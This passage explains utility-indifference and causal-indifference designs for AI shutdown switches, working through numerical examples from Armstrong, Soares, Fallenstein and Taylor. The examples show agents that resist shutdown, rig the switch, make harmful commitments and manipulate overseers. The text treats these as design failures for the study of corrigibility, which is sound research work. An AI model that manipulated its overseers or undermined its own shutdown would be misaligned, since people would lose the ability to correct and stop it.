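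The theorem also doesn't settle ties. If resisting loses the agent nothing under U_N, both actions have the same expected utility and the agent might take either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) treats this as a serious weakness, because if an agent is kept exactly indifferent, its choice will often be undefined. The same paper examines a cruder kind of compensation, which gives the agent whatever utility it would expect to receive once it has reached the state where the shutdown happens. This may leave the agent with a reason to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent that has no shutdown button, because the compensation covers the shutdown itself but not anything the agent loses by reaching that state.

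### Planning as if no press will come

An ordinary U_N-maximiser would calculate the same quantity, E[U_N | no press ; a1], if it were sure that nobody would press the switch. By Theorem 5, the agent therefore acts exactly like such a maximiser before the observation, and it continues to act like a U_N-maximiser if nobody presses the switch. The agent's estimate of the probability of a press may be accurate, but it does not affect the agent's choice.

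Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a coin. An agent that gets the same reward on heads whatever it does will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. An agent convinced that heads was impossible would bet the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two agents always act alike if the event is "unriggable", meaning that the agent can't influence its probability. For such events, a constant reward when the event happens is enough. Utility indifference needs f because the agent can influence the probability of a press.

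Sometimes a designer wants an agent to disregard a future change in its goals. In another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door, it loses a point whenever it asks for ID or a human check leads to a correction. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. Half the visitors are adults, looks correctly indicate whether a visitor is an adult two-thirds of the time, and humans check 1% of the visitors whose ID the robot hasn't checked. A robot that maximises the sum of the two rewards gives everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for going by looks.

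Armstrong and O'Rourke propose giving the robot a one-off payment when it moves to the bar. The payment adds what the robot could still have expected to earn under the door reward and subtracts what it expects to earn under the bar reward, so future drinks no longer affect how it hands out wristbands. The robot loses an average of 1/200 of a point per visitor in corrections if it gives everybody a wristband, but only 1/300 if it goes by looks. It therefore goes by looks, and later serves whoever has a wristband. This payment handles a single change at a known time. Soares and colleagues note that in a longer version of the shutdown model, f would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations.

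The drawback is that the agent makes no preparations for a press, however likely it is. Suppose it can gain 5 points of U_N by acting now or 8 by acting after the observation, but a press is 99% likely and would shut it down before it could gain the 8. An ordinary U_N-maximiser would take the 5, since waiting yields only 0.08 on average. The compensated agent waits, because only the case without a press affects its choice, and in that case waiting gains more. Armstrong proves a result of this kind in his 2015 paper. He also notes that the agent will sacrifice anything it might value after the change for a slight gain under its present utility function, which he considers a necessary but possibly undesirable feature of indifference.

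An agent compensated in this way plans as if no shutdown instruction will come, so its utility function gives it no reason to preserve its ability to obey one. It has no reason, for example, to keep its work in a state that it could safely abandon, or to make its successors obey shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can secure a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions, but only if the overseer remains vigilant and the agent is able to obey regardless of its earlier behavior. The agent must also assign some probability to every possible instruction, and caution must not reduce its utility.

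### Where the idea came from

Armstrong's 2010 report begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that planned to turn against people would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would have no reason to do this, and the explosives would still work.

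Armstrong groups together possible worlds that have the same history up to the moment when a random event decides whether the explosives go off. In the worlds where the explosives go off, he subtracts the average utility of those worlds from the AI's utility and adds the average utility of the worlds in the same group where they don't. These two corrections are the original forms of the penalty and the bonus. The programmers can apply them without understanding what the AI's utility function will lead it to do.

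In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that anyone able to inspect the utility function could check whether it favoured good outcomes. Armstrong replied that knowing what the function is does not tell people whether they will like its results. Another reader suggested making the AI certain that the explosives would never go off. Armstrong agreed that this would have the same effect, but he did not want a powerful AI to have false beliefs, partly because it might discover the tampering. In 2015 he added that "the button will never be pushed" is complicated to define for a machine.

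The second reader also doubted that indifference would help much in the detonator story. The AI would still have to guard against other countermeasures, such as someone cutting its power, so it would appear cooperative until it could survive all of them. Armstrong conceded most of this, and suggested only that people might gain some time while the AI dealt with the other countermeasures first. The reader's point also applies to f, because f compensates the agent only for the press written into its utility function.

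Armstrong's 2015 paper extended the method from shutdown to replacing any utility function with another. When the change happens, the agent receives the expected value of its old function, calculated as if the change had failed, and loses the expected value of its new one. Soares and colleagues cite this paper as the source of the technique they modify. Arbital describes the 2010 report as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility, but not a successful one.

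Armstrong's original corrections depend on a random event that should be beyond the agent's control. In the variant, f depends on the press itself and on an average over everything that might happen without a press. The agent can raise that average by changing which outcomes lead to a press, for example by building an arm that presses the switch whenever a coin lands tails.

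## The outcome pump: linking shutdown to bad news

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless the user's chosen outcome occurs. If the user chooses heads and then tosses a coin, the coin lands heads, because the machine resets every future in which it lands tails. In the story, physicists explain that such futures are inconsistent and so never happen. If the chosen outcome is too unlikely, the machine breaks down before producing it.

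The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and 1% after tails, the odds on a fair coin go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. This is ordinary conditional probability, since heads and tails start out equally likely but only 1% of heads avoid a reset, compared with 99% of tails.

Yudkowsky was writing about how much a wish leaves out, and in 2024 he added a note stressing that the example is not about AI. The user in his story wants to get his mother out of a burning building, and sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump resets almost every future in which the user presses it. The pump therefore favours futures in which he doesn't press the button, including those in which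 he can't. He reaches for it, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

An agent with the compensating term f calculates in much the same way as an outcome pump, though it has no time machine. It scores each first action by E[U_N | no press ; a1], the average U_N in the cases where no press occurs. If the agent can arrange for presses to follow bad outcomes, those outcomes drop out of the average, and it plans as if it had prevented them.

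### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss worth 10 under U_N for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can just watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the switch if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, whether the switch is pressed is independent of the coin. Learning that no press occurred leaves the probability of heads at 0.5, so watching scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. With the arm in place, the switch stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The probability of heads given no press is therefore 1, and building the arm scores (1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10, so the agent builds it.

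The extra 5 points come from the compensating term. Suppose shutting down is worth 2 under U_S. With the arm, f is 10 − 2 = 8. On heads, the arm doesn't press the switch, and the agent gets 10 under U_N. On tails, the arm presses the switch, and the agent gets 2 + 8 = 10. The term is meant to replace what the agent lost by being shut down, but here it raises the agent's utility on tails to what it would have got on heads.

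The coin still lands heads half the time with the arm in place. The agent knows this, and would accept even odds on the toss if the bet paid out regardless of a press. It will still give up some U_N to build the arm. If building it lowers U_N by 4 points whichever way the coin lands, heads is worth 6 and tails −4. Building the arm then scores 6, which still beats watching, although the average U_N over both sides of the coin has fallen from 5 to 1.

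The arm doesn't contradict Theorem 4, under which the agent won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. The theorem measures utility by the average U_N without a press, and the arm raises that average. The agent loses no utility by this measure when it uses the arm, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

The same reasoning can also lead the agent to prevent presses. If somebody has already built an arm that presses the switch on heads, the absence of a press implies tails, so leaving the arm alone scores 0 and removing it scores 5. An indifferent agent may therefore cause presses after bad news and prevent them after good news, violating the third and second of the five conditions.

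### Betting everything on a lottery ticket

The good outcome doesn't have to be likely. Suppose an agent has assets worth 100 under U_N and is offered a lottery ticket that costs everything it has and has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 101. An ordinary U_N-maximiser values the ticket at about 0.0001 and refuses. An indifferent agent can buy the ticket and build a device that presses the switch unless the ticket wins. Given that the switch isn't pressed, the ticket must have won, so this plan scores 101, compared with 100 for keeping the assets. The agent therefore buys the ticket, and in 999,999 cases out of a million it loses everything and then switches itself off.

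Soares and colleagues note that the preferred outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. An indifferent agent might take wild gambles and arrange for the shutdown button to be pressed after all but the best results. Unlike an ordinary maximiser, it doesn't demand a larger prize as the odds get worse, because once every loss is followed by a press, the probability of winning no longer affects its score.

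### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Another way of combining U_N and U_S leads to the same fault. Arbital considers an agent that always gives the two functions the same weights, for instance by maximising

0.75 × E[U_N | no press ; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press ; a].

The agent plans as if the probability of a press were 0.25, whatever the true probability is, so it gains nothing merely by making a press more or less likely. Unlike the compensated agent, it also cares how well it would do under U_S after a press.

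Now suppose an asteroid will strike Earth with probability 0.99. To put numbers on Arbital's example, let U_N be 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it strikes, and let U_S be 50 either way. If the agent does nothing and presses are unrelated to the asteroid, its score is (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 50) = 13.25. But the agent can take control of the switch and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Given no press, the asteroid has missed, so the score rises to (0.75 × 100) + (0.25 × 50) = 87.5.

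The asteroid still has a 99% chance of striking, but the agent now plans as if the chance were only 25%, because every strike is in the part of the calculation with a weight of 0.25. Similarly, if the agent committed to pressing the switch whenever a lottery ticket lost, it would treat the ticket as having a 75% chance of winning.

Making U_S depend on the asteroid as well doesn't solve the problem. If U_S is also 100 for a miss and 0 for a strike, doing nothing scores 1 and linking presses to strikes scores 75. A strike was already almost certain in the cases with a press, so the agent loses very little expected utility by making it certain there.

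Arbital distinguishes this from the fault of the simple splice, in which an agent steers the switch because it expects more utility on one side of a press than on the other. An agent with spliced utilities might want a press because the asteroid strike is less bad under U_S than under U_N. The agent with fixed weights does not prefer either side. It gains by "shunting" strikes, in Arbital's word, into the cases where a press occurs, which changes the outcomes that accompany presses rather than how often presses occur.

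### When an agent can pump

An agent can pump whenever it scores plans conditional on an event that it can correlate with outcomes. For a plan a and an outcome x, Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

p(x | no press ; a) = p(x ; a) × p(no press | x ; a) / p(no press ; a).

The last two terms compare how often x occurs without a press following it with how often this is true of outcomes in general. If a press is equally likely after every outcome, the terms cancel, and the agent plans with the true probabilities of the outcomes. Otherwise it gives too much weight to outcomes that are less likely to lead to a press. The same equation describes the Outcome Pump, with resets in place of presses, although the pump removes futures from the world while the agent only leaves them out of its calculation.

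The correlation is what matters, and it can change even if the overall probability of a press does not. Suppose the overseer normally decides whether to press by tossing a second coin, so a press has probability 0.5 and is independent of the first coin. The agent disconnects the second coin and wires the switch to press when the first one lands tails. The probability of a press is still 0.5, but the agent's score has risen from 5 to 10. If these are the agent's only options, the press even meets Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition of "unriggable", which requires only that the agent's policy never affects the probability of the event. They also mention a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", which they discuss elsewhere.

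The event can also be something other than a button press. In Armstrong's original detonator story, the AI plans as if a random event will stop the explosives from going off. If the AI could rig that event so that the explosives went off unless its lottery ticket won, it would plan as if the ticket were certain to win.

### Pumping through the overseer

The agent doesn't need an arm or any access to the switch if it can influence when the overseer presses it. The table shows how the agent's score in the coin case depends on the overseer's behaviour.

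| Probability of a press after heads | Probability of a press after tails | Probability of heads given no press | Agent's score | How often a press occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 94.5% |

If the overseer presses with probability 0.1 whatever the coin shows, the agent scores 5, the same as for watching. If the agent can raise that probability to 0.9 after tails, its score rises to 9. Out of 100 tosses, 45 end in heads without a press and only 5 end in tails without one. In the last row, the agent is shut down almost every time, yet its score is slightly higher. The score depends on how many times more often heads goes without a press than tails does, not on how often the overseer presses overall.

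Soares and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent might exploit this. The first is to commit itself to destructive acts whenever it is disappointed, so that its overseers will press the switch. The damage counts against the agent only when no press follows. Suppose the agent arranges to do damage after tails that lowers U_N by 100 points. If this makes the overseer press with probability 0.9 after tails, and the probability after heads stays at 0.1, the plan scores (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) = −1, so the agent would rather just watch. If the damage is alarming enough to raise the probability of a press after tails to 0.99, the plan scores about 8.8, and the agent prefers it. Its best plan may therefore be to do damage that the overseer can't ignore.

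The agent has to make this commitment before the coin lands. If it recalculates after seeing tails, all the remaining cases without a press are cases of tails, and the damage would only lower its score from 0 to −100. It would therefore need something that acts automatically, such as a machine or successor that does the damage on tails. The tiny arm is a harmless example of such a commitment.

The second way is to change overseers who would press on good news, like those in the third row of the table. They press with probability 0.9 after heads, so the agent scores only 1. If the agent can make them press no more often after heads than after tails, its score rises to 5.

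This second incentive undermines the purpose of the switch, and it is strongest where U_N is most badly wrong. "Good news" means good according to U_N, which may be wrong. If U_N mistakenly rewards the agent for taking over factories, its overseers will probably try to shut it down just after it has taken over a great many. Soares and colleagues conclude that an agent that foresaw this would have a reason to modify the programmers so that they would not react this way.

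A good overseer can create the correlation without any help from the agent. *Human Control* calls an overseer vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they expect it to be better than letting the agent continue. Suppose an indifferent agent can choose between a safe plan worth 10 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 12 or to cause a disaster worth −1,000. If the overseer presses the shutdown button exactly when the disaster is coming, the agent values the risky plan at 12. It therefore chooses the risky plan without having tampered with anything, and half the time the overseer faces a disaster that shutdown may not stop.

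### Gambling and frequent shutdowns

Linking shutdown to bad news doesn't make good outcomes more likely. An overseer would see an indifferent agent stake its resources on long shots and be shut down when they failed, as they nearly always would. Before the shutdown button is pressed, such an agent technically behaves like a U_N-maximiser, as the fifth condition requires, but like one that believes its bets can't fail.

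Soares and colleagues concede that the coin case looks innocuous. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that an agent may sometimes cause its own shutdown might even welcome an arm that turns the agent off when things go badly. But "badly" is defined by U_N, so the arm would not shut the agent down after outcomes that U_N wrongly rates as good. The arm also affects which plans the agent chooses. The indifferent agent builds it so that it can ignore the possibility of failure, and then takes risks that it would otherwise have refused. A device that shut the agent down after a failure without influencing its plans might well be useful.

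### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which conditions on the agent's own act. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

*Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein, 2014) shows how expensive this can become. An agent that follows evidential decision theory has invested in a company, and there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A trustworthy researcher who is very good at predicting the agent finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher emails the agent a request for the money in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the email, the researcher explains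 all this without saying which case has occurred.

Once the agent has the email, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. Losing $100 million looks better than losing $150 million, so the agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent known to pay gets the email 99.6% of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average, including losses from the scandals that happen anyway. An agent known to refuse gets the email only when there is a scandal and loses an average of $0.6 million.

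A commenter on Fallenstein's post adds that an agent that knew of the scheme in advance would avoid the payment by sending the researcher's emails to its spam folder. Filtering the emails costs much less than paying, but it is still an odd way to deal with news.

The indifferent agent makes a similar kind of trade when it pays for an arm that has no effect on the coin. It is not simply following evidential decision theory, however, as a pair of formulas in Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, makes clear. They divide the state of the world into factors K, which the act can't influence, and factors C, which it can. An act A then has the value

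- Σ p(K | A) × Σ p(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A) in evidential decision theory, and
- Σ p(K) × Σ p(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A) in causal decision theory,

where the first sum is over K and the second over C. The theories differ only in the first probability. Evidential decision theory lets the act count as evidence about factors it can't influence, and causal decision theory does not.

The coin is one of these factors. Building the arm is not evidence about how the coin will land, so p(heads | arm) and p(heads) are both 0.5. An agent that maximised U_N would therefore expect no gain from the arm under either theory. The indifferent agent uses p(heads | no press ; arm), which is 1. It resembles an evidential agent because its act changes the weight it gives to something it can't influence. But it conditions on the absence of a press, whereas an evidential agent conditions only on its own act.

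Switching the agent to causal decision theory would therefore not remove the pump. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent's first action is already an intervention. Building the arm causes the combined utility U to be 10 whichever way the coin lands, because it changes the size of the compensation. The agent makes no mistake by the standard of U. The programmers introduced the fault when they defined f in terms of what happens given no press.

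This also means the case against the pump doesn't depend on whether Lewis was right about evidential decision theory, a question philosophers still dispute. Lewis relied on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the million is already in the box or it isn't. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is a poor test of Lewis's charge. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, but for reasons unrelated to managing the news.

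In their own example, John's captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free him or torture him. In each of two rounds, a light shows red with probability 0.9 if he is to be tortured and 0.1 if he is to be freed. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to tamper with the light so that it is certain to show red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, and he is sure that he always decides the same way.

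If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the light may be red because he rigged it, so it is weaker evidence of torture and the chance looks lower. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying, even though the coin has already landed. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend keeping the dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this argument depends on a disputed view of how John should treat evidence when he doesn't know which round he is in. They also cite Arif Ahmed, who prefers to reserve the "ostrich" label for theories that, unlike evidential decision theory, recommend manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful.

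The coin case is simpler because it doesn't depend on how the agent should interpret evidence. John weakens a signal so that bad news means less, whereas the indifferent agent strengthens one so that the absence of a press guarantees good news. The usual defence of evidential decision theory, that an agent knows why it is acting, can't help here, since the agent already understands the signal and has correct beliefs about the arm and the coin. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might reason counterfactually about the switch, asking what would happen if no press occurred rather than conditioning on the fact that none did.

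## Changing the probabilities the agent plans with

The indifferent agent builds the arm because it plans with the probability of heads given no press, which the arm raises from 0.5 to 1. One way to remove the pump is to change the probabilities the agent uses. In Armstrong's original report, a random event decided whether a press took effect. In later proposals, the agent either chooses an action consistent with the press probability that action produces, or reasons as if somebody had set the switch from outside.

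### A switch that sometimes fails

Suppose the signal from the switch travels along a wire that very occasionally fails. The agent changes to U_S only if somebody presses the switch and the signal gets through. Otherwise it carries on with U_N. In Fallenstein's formal version of this design, a press that gets through gives the agent

U_S − E[U_S | press, signal through ; a1] + E[U_N | press, signal blocked ; a1].

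The penalty works as before, but the bonus is now the average U_N in the rare cases where somebody presses the switch and the wire fails. Fallenstein then works out the agent's expected utility case by case.

1. Without a press, the agent gets U_N, which averages E[U_N | no press ; a1].
2. After a press that the wire blocks, it also gets U_N, which averages E[U_N | press, signal blocked ; a1].
3. After a press that gets through, the two U_S terms cancel on average and leave E[U_N | press, signal blocked ; a1] again.

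The score of a first action is therefore

p(no press ; a1) × E[U_N | no press ; a1] + p(press ; a1) × E[U_N | press, signal blocked ; a1].

A U_N-maximiser would use the same formula if it knew how likely a press was but believed that the wire would always fail.

In the coin case, building the arm now gains the agent nothing. Heads is worth 10 and leads to no press. Tails leads to a press, but with the wire broken the agent is still left with tails, which is worth 0. Building the arm scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5, the same as watching. The wire fails independently of the coin, so its failure is no evidence about how the coin landed. The agent plans with the wrong probability for the wire and the right ones for everything that doesn't depend on it.

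This protection works only if the agent can't touch the wire. If it can, it makes sure that somebody presses the switch, and it cuts the wire only if the coin lands heads. A press with a blocked signal then implies heads, and the score is 10. Fallenstein found no way to build a pump when the wire is out of reach, but was not sure that anyone could prove that it can't be done.

The agent would still accept a ruinous bet, because it can make its wealth depend on the wire even if it can't affect the wire itself. Suppose the wire fails once in a million times, the agent has assets worth 100 under U_N, and a businessperson has ten times as much. The agent promises to have its switch pressed and offers a bet. If the signal gets through, the businessperson takes everything the agent owns, and if the wire fails, the agent takes everything the businessperson owns. The agent scores this plan at 1,100,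 because it plans as if the wire were certain to fail. Its true average is about 0.001. (Fallenstein's wire is far more reliable and fails with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke's gambler, who bets on tails at any odds, has the same fault. Here the bet also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, which the third of the five conditions forbids. Fallenstein tried a variant that avoids conditioning on impossible events, but found that the agent would still make the bet.

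### Looking for a stable action

An agent that gives U_N and U_S fixed weights plans with a press probability that may be wrong. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the correct probability for whichever action the agent ends up taking. Arbital starts with a simple version of their rule. An action a0 is stable if no other action a scores higher on

p(no press ; a0) × E[U_N | no press ; a] + p(press ; a0) × E[U_S | press ; a].

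The weights come from a0 and stay fixed while the agent compares it with the alternatives.

This version fails the coin case. Suppose shutting down is worth 2 under U_S. Building the arm makes the probability of a press 0.5. At that probability, building scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 6, and watching scores (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 2) = 3.5. Building the arm is therefore stable, while watching is stable only if a press is certain anyway.

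In other cases, no action is stable. Arbital's example is again the asteroid that will strike Earth with probability 0.99. Suppose a miss is worth 100 and a strike 0 under both utility functions, and the probability of a press starts at 0.1. The agent's best option is to commit to pressing the switch if and only if the asteroid strikes. This scores 90, because strikes then have a weight of only 0.1. But the commitment raises the probability of a press to 0.99. With that weight, the agent would rather press if and only if the asteroid misses, which scores 99. This new commitment lowers the probability of a press to 0.01, so the agent prefers its original commitment again. Doing nothing scores 1 at each of these probabilities.

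Taylor's full version, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), allows the agent to choose at random between actions. According to Arbital, it also treats the button press as an intervention, so an action can't score higher just because it is correlated with the press. Taylor intends the method for more than shutdown switches. For example, an agent might maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect it has through the program that calculates the reward, so it would have no reason to rewrite that program.

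Her example is a game with four actions. An overseer presses the button if the agent makes ten paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed the button.

| Action | Does a press occur? | Utility if no press | Utility if press | Better action with the button held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down | No | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 1 |
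| 4. Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 3 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down, the button is not pressed, and in that case it would have done better to make ten paperclips. If it makes ten paperclips, the button is pressed, and in that case it would have done better to shut down.

Now suppose the agent makes ten paperclips with probability r and shuts down otherwise. The probability of a press is then r, so shutting down scores 10r and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − r). The two scores are equal, at 5, when r is 0.5. Pressing the button then scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5, so the agent has no reason to do either. The solution is therefore an even mixture of shutting down and making ten paperclips.

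Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a solution of this kind always exists. A program that finds Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, could also find these solutions. But the proof does not show that the solution is good. In the game, the agent expects 5 and always gets 0, because it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button and makes ten paperclips only when somebody will press it. Destroying the button would have earned it 9.

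A longer game shows a more serious problem. The agent has ten steps, and at each one it can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy the button. The overseer presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent scores one point per paperclip if the button is never pressed, and otherwise one point for every step at which it shuts down or is already off.

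One solution is to make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, and then shut down. The probability of a press is 0.5, and the agent expects (0.5 × 7.5) + (0.5 × 2.5) = 5. It can do equally well by making seven paperclips half the time and ten the other half, but then it sometimes goes on making paperclips after the overseer has pressed the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this, but couldn't find one that the agent would keep after reflecting on the rule.

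### Setting the switch by intervention

Intervention also works without a search for stable actions. A designer can pick a fixed probability p and have the agent choose the action with the highest

(1 − p) × E[U_N | do(no press), a] + p × E[U_S | do(press), a].

Fixed-weight mixing has the same form but conditions on the press. This method instead uses do(no press), which cuts the link from the arm to the switch. An unpressed switch is therefore not evidence of heads, just as a barometer reading is not evidence of fine weather when someone is holding the needle in place.

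The arm therefore leaves the probability of heads at 0.5 in both parts of the calculation. With p at 0.25 and shutdown worth 2, watching scores (0.75 × 5) + (0.25 × 2) = 4.25. If building the arm doesn't lower U_N, it also scores 4.25, and the agent is indifferent between the two. If the arm lowers U_N by 4 points, building it scores only 1.25.

The agent can't use its overseer as an outcome pump either. The indifferent agent valued the risky plan at 12 because its overseer would press the switch before any disaster. Under do(no press), the average includes the disaster, so the risky plan is worth (0.5 × 12) − (0.5 × 1,000) = −494 under U_N. The agent therefore takes the safe plan, worth 10, provided the risky plan isn't worth more under U_S.

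The agent also has some reason to prepare for shutdown, because U_S depends on what it did beforehand. Suppose an agent is constructing a building and can keep its cranes in a state that is safe to abandon. Doing so lowers U_N from 100 to 98 and raises U_S after a press from 0 to 20. With p at 0.25, preparing scores 78.5 and not preparing scores 75. A compensated agent compares only 98 with 100, so it doesn't prepare.

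In this example, the agent prepares whenever p is above 1/11, however likely a press really is. The designer could also get more preparation by multiplying U_S by a larger number, since only the combined weight of p and the scale matters. Choosing that weight is difficult because, as a participant in an online discussion of the 2015 paper pointed out, the decisions with the most at stake under U_N are both the most dangerous and the most likely to have U_N outweigh preparation. An agent that thought it had to take over the world to save it might decide that making its helpers obey shutdown commands wasn't worth the risk of failure. Giving U_S enough weight to prevent this could make it dominate every small decision. The participant proposed designing U_S to penalise large failures more heavily than small ones.

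### A single counterfactual utility function

The same participant showed how to build this behaviour into one utility function. Let b stand for any second action the agent might take. Then

U = (1 − p) × U_N(a1, o, a2) + p × max_b U_S(a1, o, b) if no press occurs, and

U = p × U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) × max_b U_N(a1, o, b) if a press occurs.

Without a press, only the U_N term depends on the second action, so the agent maximises U_N. After a press, only the U_S term does, so it maximises U_S. In both cases, once the agent has chosen its best second action, its total is

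(1 − p) × max_b U_N(a1, o, b) + p × max_b U_S(a1, o, b).

The agent's utility therefore doesn't depend on whether the observation counts as a press, given everything else in the observation. This follows from the algebra, without any assumption about what causes presses. In the coin case with p = 0.25, heads is worth 8 and tails 0.5, with or without the arm, so both actions score 4.25.

Someone from the research group behind the paper replied with a shorter formula. It gives the agent U_N + E[U_S | do(press)] if there is no press and U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)] if there is one. They suggested, with little confidence, that this met all the paper's conditions. They were cautious because the group had taken a while to notice that an agent with its earlier design would manage the news.

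The shorter formula fails the coin case if the agent calculates both expectations before its observation, as the same person later specified. With the arm, heads gives 10 + 2 = 12 and tails gives 2 + 5 = 7, for an average of 9.5, while watching averages 7. On tails, the arm replaces a U_N of 0 with the average over both sides of the coin, so the agent has a reason to build the arm. The longer formula avoids this because it compensates the agent for the side that came up.

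### What has been proved about causal indifference

*Human Control* calls the intervention rule causal indifference and proves that, with a suitable U_S, the agent will obey if an obedient policy exists. Let U_S be 0 if the agent shuts down and −k if it doesn't. If k is large enough, any chance of disobeying under do(press) lowers expected utility by more than the agent could gain under U_N, so an obedient policy has higher expected utility than every disobedient one.

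Utility indifference works only if the agent can still obey after any first action it might choose. Causal indifference requires only that at least one first action leave the agent able to obey, and the agent will choose such an action.

However, the guarantee requires more than obedience: the theorem also assumes that the agent's best policies leave the overseer vigilant and do no harm on average if the agent is shut down. The same paper gives a counterexample without these assumptions. Manipulating the overseer brings the agent a small gain, and a manipulated overseer sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they want. The agent obeys every request it gets, but it manipulates the overseer for the gain. The human's average utility is then −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

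Causal indifference removes the agent's reason to manipulate people in order to change the request, but not other reasons to manipulate them. It also gives the agent no reason to keep them informed.

### What the agent ignores

Cutting the links into the switch also makes the agent ignore the evidence that a press would provide. Suppose a factory is on fire 1% of the time, and the overseer presses the switch with probability 0.9 during a fire and 0.001 otherwise. About 90% of presses then happen during fires. But under do(press), the probability of a fire is still 0.01, so the agent mostly prepares to be shut down on days without a fire. Its shutdown plans would be least suited to fires, when people are most likely to need them.

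The agent may also plan for situations that its evidence rules out. If it can see that somebody is about to press the switch, it still gives a weight of 1 − p to a world where that person doesn't succeed. Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability at or near zero, but describes this as an open question.

Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016) suggests that people in that other world might use bombs if they tried to press the button and it wouldn't go down. An agent that planned for this would have a reason to defend itself, or to keep people from wanting to press the button. The designers could tell people not to use bombs when the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. She attributes the problem to the agent's strange beliefs about how a button press relates to people's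 intentions. The same problem arises if a rare event simulates the intervention, as in Armstrong's design. She would prefer a form of indifference without such counterfactuals, but doubts whether one exists.

Other people can exploit the agent's concern for a world that won't occur. In the discussion of the 2015 paper, a participant imagined an agent that knows its switch will be pressed. Somebody offers to take 1 point of U_N from it now and return 2 if the switch registers no press. Under do(no press), the agent gains 1 point from the deal. If U_S doesn't depend on the deal, the agent accepts it for any p below 1 and is certain to lose the point.

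The agent would refuse a similar deal that depended on whether a person physically pushed the button. The intervention changes only what the switch registers, so the agent would still expect the push and the loss. But someone could still offer the deal that works. The person who wrote the shorter formula accepted this objection. An obvious fix is to have the agent assume that nothing else in the world depends on what the switch registers, but the same person called this "horribly hacky" and difficult to set up.

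### Intervening on what people want

A later online proposal for a "stop button" applies the intervention to people instead of the switch. The agent maximises the sum of two terms. The first is calculated as if somebody tries to press the button, and it rewards the agent if the button gets pressed and the agent shuts down. The second is U_N, calculated as if nobody tries. The agent acts as if a coin toss outside its control had decided what people want.

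This gives the agent a reason to keep the button working, because it needs people to succeed if they want to press it. It has no reason to change what people want, because each term fixes that by supposition. The agent would gain nothing from the arm, since the arm affects neither the coin nor anyone's wishes. The author suggested training the agent in a simulated world with separate models of physics and of people, so that the trainers could swap in people who wanted to press the button.

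Nate Soares, who led the 2015 paper, objected that if a hidden coin decides which term counts, the agent gains by finding out how it landed. It could do so by frightening people and seeing whether they reach for the button. The proposal's author replied that people's wishes could change partway through a training run. Soares answered that the agent would then keep testing people, and might protect itself from shutdown until it had learned the answer.

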